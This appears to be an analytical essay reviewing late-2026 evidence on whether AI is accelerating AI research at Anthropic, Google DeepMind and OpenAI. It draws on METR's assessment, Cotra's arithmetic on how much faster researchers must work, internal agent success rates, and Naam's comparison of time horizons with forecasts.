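According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, results for unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, without a lasting change of pace. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. Even specialists had expected a smaller speedup. Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

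Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration in AI progress. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

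Outsiders can't check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full access might not have settled the question.

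METR has disagreed with Anthropic's judgements. In May, METR (2026) found that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, it reviewed a later report and thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

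Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must make researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Capabilities improve through more computing power and better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress and computing power continues to grow at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If computing power supplied a third, methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not be responsible for the whole acceleration.

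Better methods in turn need both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally:

rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same amount of computing power, doubling the rate of progress takes 4 times as much labour and tripling it takes 9 times as much. New methods also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the faster pace. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers now need a tenfold speed-up, equivalent to each of them doing ten days' work in one.

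The square root is a guess, although it is close to what AI Impacts' surveys implied about research effort. The 4-to-9 range would become about 3 to 5 if labour counted for two thirds instead of half, and 8 to 27 if it counted for one third. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, close to the tenfold estimate. But METR's May review had found an Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

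This changes the calculation when extending a trend. Suppose the remaining gaps would take 24 months to close at the old pace. At twice that pace, they take 12 months. If the pace starts at twice the old one and then doubles every six months, they take about seven and a half months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for recent models already includes whatever help AI gave in building them, so a forecaster should add only further acceleration to avoid counting the same effect twice. Nobody has measured that further acceleration yet.

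### Two statements from Google

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

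On 29 November, however, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements may be accurate. AI's contribution could have grown quickly in the weeks between them, or it could have been large all along and offset the rising difficulty of finding improvements, which would keep the index on a straight line. An interview is also weaker evidence than a measured index. For now, Google's measured evidence doesn't support a doubling of progress there, so METR's finding may be specific to Anthropic.

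### What agents finish inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. For each day of human work, AI agents in the research organisation ran for the equivalent of 3.1 working days. By November, the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

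More activity doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more progress. OpenAI's researchers each ran a record number of experiments, but they also had much more computing power. Agents did very little of the high-level planning. The company expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the new bottlenecks.

OpenAI also measured how often its agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, grouped by how long each would probably have taken a person. It updated these figures in November in *The jagged frontier* (2026). The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

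| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. An average over both hides this difference, much as the total score in *A Definition of AGI* hid the missing abilities.

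These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents failed at or needed help with about two thirds of tasks that would take a person half a day to a day. The announcement could still be true of tasks with unusually clear instructions. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, later than most of the dates in the forecast by Lifland and colleagues.

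### Horizons 33 and 41 times too long

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared the companies' data with the well-known forecasts. Naam estimated what METR's time horizon would be for models as capable as the ones these companies used. At 80% success, Naam's estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times the horizon based on Google's data. The original *AI 2027* scenario was further off, at 111 times OpenAI's horizon and 114 times Google's.

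Naam also compared the companies' figures with an estimate of the best model's horizon on 1 September, 26.7 hours at 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to mark the answers, while real work is messy even in computer science.

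The two kinds of data differ in more than the messiness of the tasks.

| | METR's main tests | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set | Whatever researchers asked for |
| Human time | Timed for most tasks, otherwise an expert's estimate | Estimated |
| Success | Scored by a program, with checks for cheating | Judged by an AI classifier |
| Human help | None | A researcher can step in at any point |
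| Unclear outcomes | Rare, because tasks have a scoring rule | Left out |

Some of these differences make OpenAI's agents look worse. A researcher may correct an agent that might have recovered by itself, and the task then doesn't count as unaided. Safety drivers' takeovers distorted the figures for driverless cars in the same way. Researchers probably also hand over harder work as the agents improve, which keeps the success rate down. METR's human times come from people new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume an employee who already knows the code, the same task will count as shorter in OpenAI's data. Leaving out unclear outcomes could make the agents look better, if many of those outcomes were failures.

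Impossible tasks may explain a large part of the gap at 80%. METR can check that a person is able to do a task, but no one can fulfill some real requests, for example because the researcher's idea doesn't work. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, a model has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On GPT-5's curve from METR's tests, this would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to about four and a half, but the 50% horizon only from 137 minutes to 88. If 20% or more were impossible, no model would have an 80% horizon.

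Naam's headline ratios don't cover the 50% horizon, but it can be estimated from OpenAI's two success rates for each month. Fitting METR's formula to those rates, with about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two time ranges, gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. These estimates are rough because each uses only two points, but both are close to the range that OpenAI measured.

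OpenAI's agents had a horizon of 2.2 hours, about an eighteenth of METR's estimate for the best models, which was about a working week. But their horizon had doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon from the same calculation rose only from 13 minutes to 16. That is consistent with Naam's finding of very slow growth, but the 80% figures depend on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours, where the published figures give no direct evidence.

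The forecasters' figure of 26.7 hours in Naam's comparison is also uncertain. It comes from converting a capability index score into hours, which magnifies small errors, and it exceeds the 16 hours that METR's older tasks could reliably measure. If the figure is three times too high, Naam's 33-fold gap would shrink to 11-fold, which is still large.

Readers also suggested to Naam that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That would reconcile METR's finding with the data from those two companies. It also matters for the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, which relies mainly on Anthropic. Nobody outside Anthropic can test this explanation yet, because the company has not published success rates on its own work in comparable detail. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

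Even if agents at Anthropic fail as often as they do at OpenAI, METR's estimate could still be right, because METR estimated how fast models were improving, while OpenAI measured how often its agents finished a task alone. An agent that fails at two thirds of its longer tasks can still save a lot of time if researchers notice the failures quickly and can run several attempts. But a superhuman AI researcher, as Lifland and colleagues define it, would have to work without human researchers to catch its mistakes, so the low rates of unaided success matter much more for that forecast.
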